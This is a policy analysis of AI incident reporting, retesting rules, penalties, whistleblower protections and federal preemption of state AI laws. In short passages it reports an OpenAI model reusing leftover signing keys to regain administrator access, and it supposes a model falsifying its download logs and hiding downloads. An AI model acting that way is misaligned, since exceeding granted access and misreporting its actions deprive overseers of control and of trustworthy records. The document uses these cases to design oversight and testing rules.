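On November 19, 2026, members of both parties launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. After a serious incident, it would bring together developers, technical experts and officials to brief lawmakers and identify possible responses (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI*, 2026). Lau and colleagues describe it as a rapid-response body that would use members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to assess an incident's causes. Seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans (Smalley, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026).

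A caucus can act quickly because it needs no new law, and its members could press a company to preserve evidence on the day an incident becomes public. But it is a voluntary group of lawmakers and cannot issue subpoenas, as congressional committees can, so a developer could decline to attend or leave out embarrassing facts. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that in September ten House members, including the caucus co-chair Don Beyer, wrote that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents." The caucus will depend on much the same reporting unless a committee supports its requests.

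### A rule for testing again

An incident can reveal a fault in a model, the computers around it, or both. On July 19, a different OpenAI model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access. Retesting only the original model would have missed this. Developers may also lose track of related models. OpenAI had reported that all work with the affected model family was shut down by July 23, then found another version still in use on July 29.

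A statute or regulation could deal with these problems as follows:

1. Within 24 hours of discovering a reportable incident, the developer copies the weights, instructions, tools and logs to storage that the model cannot reach. It also keeps an isolated copy of the model that investigators can run.
2. Within 30 days, the developer turns the incident into a test and runs the original model on it. If the original model never fails, the developer revises the test, because it has not captured the fault.
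3. The developer runs the corrected model in the corrected environment. An outside evaluator adds variations that the developer has not seen, and the regulator sets the maximum failure rate beforehand.
4. The developer runs the test on every model that came from the same parent, trained in the same environment, learned from the faulty model's answers or uses the same vulnerable tools. None of these models may reach outside networks until it passes.
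5. The regulator gives other developers a version of the test without the company's name or any unpatched flaw. They run it within 60 days, and every developer adds it to the tests for its later models.

Suppose the model at Cedar, the invented retailer, falsifies its download logs in 30 of 100 runs of the new test. After correcting the model, Cedar needs about 300 independent runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 percent, as the regulator requires. Cedar must also test a smaller model that it trained on the faulty model's answers, even if nobody has seen the smaller model falsify anything.

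If the original fault appeared only once in 1,000 runs, Cedar would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. It could save much of that effort by using the preserved record to restart the model just before it falsified the log. Cedar would still need some complete runs, because a correction that works at that point might not stop the model from hiding its downloads earlier or by another method.

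## Penalties and overlapping state, federal and foreign law

Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer that conceals a critical safety incident from the state faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The limit doesn't rise for repeat violations. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty doesn't apply to them. Federal drafters would count each day of a violation separately, and the EU ties its maximum fine to the size of the company.

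### What a violation can cost

| Text | Maximum for ordinary violations | Maximum for defying an emergency order |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | No power to issue one |
| RAISE Act (takes effect January 1, 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No power to issue one |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | $3 million for later violations | No power to issue one |
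| FRONTIER Act (House bill, July 2026) | $1 million per violation per day | $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison if willful |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill, July 2026) | $2 million a day | $20 million a day |
| EU AI Act (in force) | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Same limit if a developer ignores a demand to restrict or withdraw a model |

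Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* reports that New York's original penalty limits were $10 million and $30 million, ten times the final ones. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, from Tom's Hardware, reports the figures for the AI Kill Switch Act.

The next table compares these amounts with the revenue of a hypothetical developer that takes in $65 billion a year, or about $178 million a day.

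| Calculation at $65 billion a year | Amount | Compared with revenue |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary violation, per day | $1 million | 0.6 percent of a day's revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order, per day | $10 million | 5.6 percent of a day's revenue |
| AI Kill Switch Act, emergency order, per day | $20 million | 11 percent of a day's revenue |
| EU AI Act, 3 percent of turnover | $1.95 billion | 11 days' revenue |

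This developer earns $1 million about every eight minutes, while Alder, the invented start-up with revenue of $30 million a year, takes 12 days to earn that much. A flat maximum penalty that applies to every frontier developer, like the FRONTIER Act's, is therefore a much greater threat to small companies than to the large ones that can cause the most harm.

Suppose the large developer releases a model a week early, without an assessment that its framework promises, and finishes the assessment a week later. If the model adds 5 percent to revenue, the extra week brings in about $62 million. The maximum penalty would be $1 million in California, if the state treated the lapse as one violation, and $7 million under the FRONTIER Act.

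But the federal penalty would not always be higher. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that the state laws don't clearly limit a continuing violation to one penalty a day, so a state might charge several violations for a single day.

Even the penalties for defying an emergency order could be too low. If the banned model brought in more than 5.6 percent of the large developer's revenue, the company would take in more from the model each day than the FRONTIER Act's $10 million daily penalty. Anyone who willfully directs a violation could also face prison, which is harder to treat as a business expense. A court would also have to order compliance once the government showed a violation.

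### Who can sue

State attorneys general enforce SB 53 and the RAISE Act. New York's law expressly denies private citizens the right to sue under it, according to Morrison Foerster. People injured by a model can still bring an ordinary negligence case, but they can't sue a developer just for filing an incident report late.

The US House text of the FRONTIER Act would let the US Attorney General seek penalties and court orders. State attorneys general who opted in to receive reports could do the same for most violations, but not for breaches of an emergency order.

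Once the US Attorney General sued a company, no state could start its own case over the same violations, and any existing state case would pause. A state could resume its case only if the federal case ended without a binding resolution on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore sue it, accept a small penalty in a binding judgment, and probably end the state's case. Congress could reduce this risk by letting states object before a court approved a settlement.

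### False statements and whistleblowers

Suppose a manager at Cedar, the invented retailer with its own frontier model, skips a promised test for biological risks to meet a launch date. Cedar's public report then states that the company followed its framework. Several engineers know this is false, but customers and officials have no way to tell.

SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The FRONTIER Act's ban is narrower and covers only knowing misstatements in a developer's report on a new model. The bill separately penalizes false registration statements and material misrepresentations in a very large developer's response to its verifier. It has no specific penalty for a false incident report, although lying to a federal agency is often a crime under other laws.

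Cedar's engineers would have some protection in California if they reported the skipped test. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may report a suspected violation of the law to the government, and a large developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53.

SB 53 gives less protection to an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous but knows of no violation. In that case, it covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." A court may have to decide whether that includes, for example, network security staff. The danger must also meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk, so an engineer who expects a model to kill 49 people might not qualify.

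California's protections don't cover outside evaluators or contractors, whom developers often hire for red-teaming. If Cedar had used a contractor for the biological test, the person best placed to report the problem could lose the contract for doing so.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. They must update the employee who made the report every month and their board every quarter. These updates make it harder for a manager to ignore a complaint, though in a team of five, colleagues may be able to guess who made it.

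The state can fine a company $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, a hundredth of the maximum fine for the violation the employee reported. The employee's own lawsuit is a stronger deterrent, because once the employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

New York removed the whistleblower section from the RAISE Act, according to Cooley. This has less effect because the state's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. LawAI notes that New York's law covers contractors, and that it covers reports of serious dangers to public health or safety even if no law was broken. A contractor who tests models may therefore have more protection in New York than in California.

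The FRONTIER Act gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The June draft had protected employees who reported violations of federal AI law.

Under the July bill, a licensed verifier would do part of a whistleblower's job. It could refer violations to federal and state attorneys general, and would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce about an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. But only very large developers would have a verifier, and it might not learn of a skipped test unless an employee felt safe mentioning it. Congress should restore the employee protections and extend them to contractors and evaluators.

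### One incident, several authorities

Suppose a thief copies the weights of Cedar's model and uses the model to disable hospital equipment in the United States and Europe, injuring patients. If the RAISE Act is in force and Cedar does business in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, it has to report the incident to authorities in all four. A federal law requiring reports would add the federal government to that list if it left the state laws in place.

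Filling out the forms takes little time because California and New York require the same four items. Cedar will find it harder to determine within a few days whether the event qualifies under each definition and when each deadline began. Its report to California on the fifteenth day may also differ from its report to New York on the third, simply because its engineers have learned more.

Every report also creates another copy of sensitive information. If five offices received the details of an unrepaired flaw, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5 percent.

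#### Replacing state law

Section 9 of the July FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding outside auditing, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases.

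The word "new" could defeat the sponsors' purpose. California could argue that SB 53's obligations already existed when Congress acted and so are not new. If a court agreed, the three laws the clause targets would survive, and only later laws would be invalid.

Section 9 protects anyone who builds an AI model, while the bill's federal duties apply only to frontier developers. A state might therefore be unable to make the developer of a small diagnostic model report safety failures, even though the FRONTIER Act wouldn't require a report either. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that loose drafting could displace laws meant to protect patients and consumers.

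The group also objects that preemption would take effect immediately, while the federal system of outside assessment would take years to build. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, states would lose their powers that day. The Under Secretary would have until December 28 to set up the reporting channel, and large developers would have until July 1, 2028, to publish their frameworks. For almost six months, a developer might not have to report ordinary incidents to any American office. The June draft would have ended preemption after three years, but the July version has no end date.

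#### Setting a federal minimum

Trahan's November revision would instead use "floor preemption," which would keep in force state laws that protect the public more than the federal law does. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective.

It can be hard to judge whether a state law is stronger or weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Suppose a state requires incident reports within 24 hours, but only when someone is injured. Its deadline is stricter than the Act's 72 hours, but it covers fewer events, so a judge would have no good way to rate the law as a whole.

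Congress could avoid the problem by having the law compare state and federal provisions one by one, as HIPAA, the federal health privacy rules, does. The 24-hour deadline would then apply to injuries and the federal deadline to everything else. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the SAFE AI Act on the same day as Trahan's summary. The act's sponsors would need similar wording if they wanted stricter state laws to survive.

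#### Accepting one report in several places

California and New York have a narrower solution, for duplicate reports only. New York's AI office can designate a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to the state's own or stricter. A developer that declares it intends to use the federal rule files its report with the federal government and sends New York a copy at the same time. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also violates New York law, so the state can still penalize it.

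The clause has no practical effect until there is a suitable federal rule. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline matches New York's, but the bill's July version would also stop New York from enforcing its reporting law, making the clause unnecessary. The seven-day deadline in Rep. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would probably be too long for New York but short enough for California.

Reports to other states or to the EU don't qualify under New York's clause. New York could extend the clause to those reports, as long as the other jurisdiction's form requires at least as much information. Federal and state officials could also agree on one form and a shared secure channel, so the developer files once and each office receives only what it needs.

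### Uniform rules or stricter states

Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI risks cross state lines. A developer usually offers the same model nationwide, so the strictest state's rules can end up applying to everyone, including people who had no vote there. A single federal office could also hire scarce specialists and see classified intelligence more easily than several state offices.

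The economic case for preempting these laws is weaker. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast. Of this, $561 billion is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, and the group counted 131 of those enacted in 2025 alone. It is very little evidence of the cost of three similar laws that apply to a few developers.

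Cooley considers it feasible to use a single compliance program for California and New York. The laws could still diverge, because New York's AI office can add reporting and publication requirements and California's agency has no similar power.

The main argument for letting states go further is that they have acted and Congress has not. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling state lawmakers a "backstop". The federal bills borrow heavily from the state laws. If Congress had blocked those laws in 2025, it would have had less experience to draw on in 2026.

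Some supporters of federal rules oppose broad preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its preemption of state laws would make it harmful on balance.

A federal minimum combined with a shared report seems the best compromise. It would remove most of the duplicate work and let states respond to dangers that Congress missed. Developers would still have to follow the strictest state's rules, but they could use common definitions and a common form.

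The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as preempted. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority.

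A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and SB 53 remains in force. But lawsuits can influence legislation even without a ruling. Colorado replaced its broader 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had decided the cases that xAI and the Justice Department had brought.

### Enforcement in the EU

Congress can't displace European law, so an American developer that sells in the EU will have to follow at least two sets of rules, whatever happens to state laws. The European Commission, through its AI Office, can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and it can impose fines.

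The AI Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2, 2026. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have fined any model developer under the act. This is weak evidence of leniency, because any formal case would be at most four months old. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened its case against X about two years before fining the company in December 2025.

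Developers also have until August 2, 2027, to bring models already on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance. Newer models have no grace period, so the first cases are more likely to involve them.
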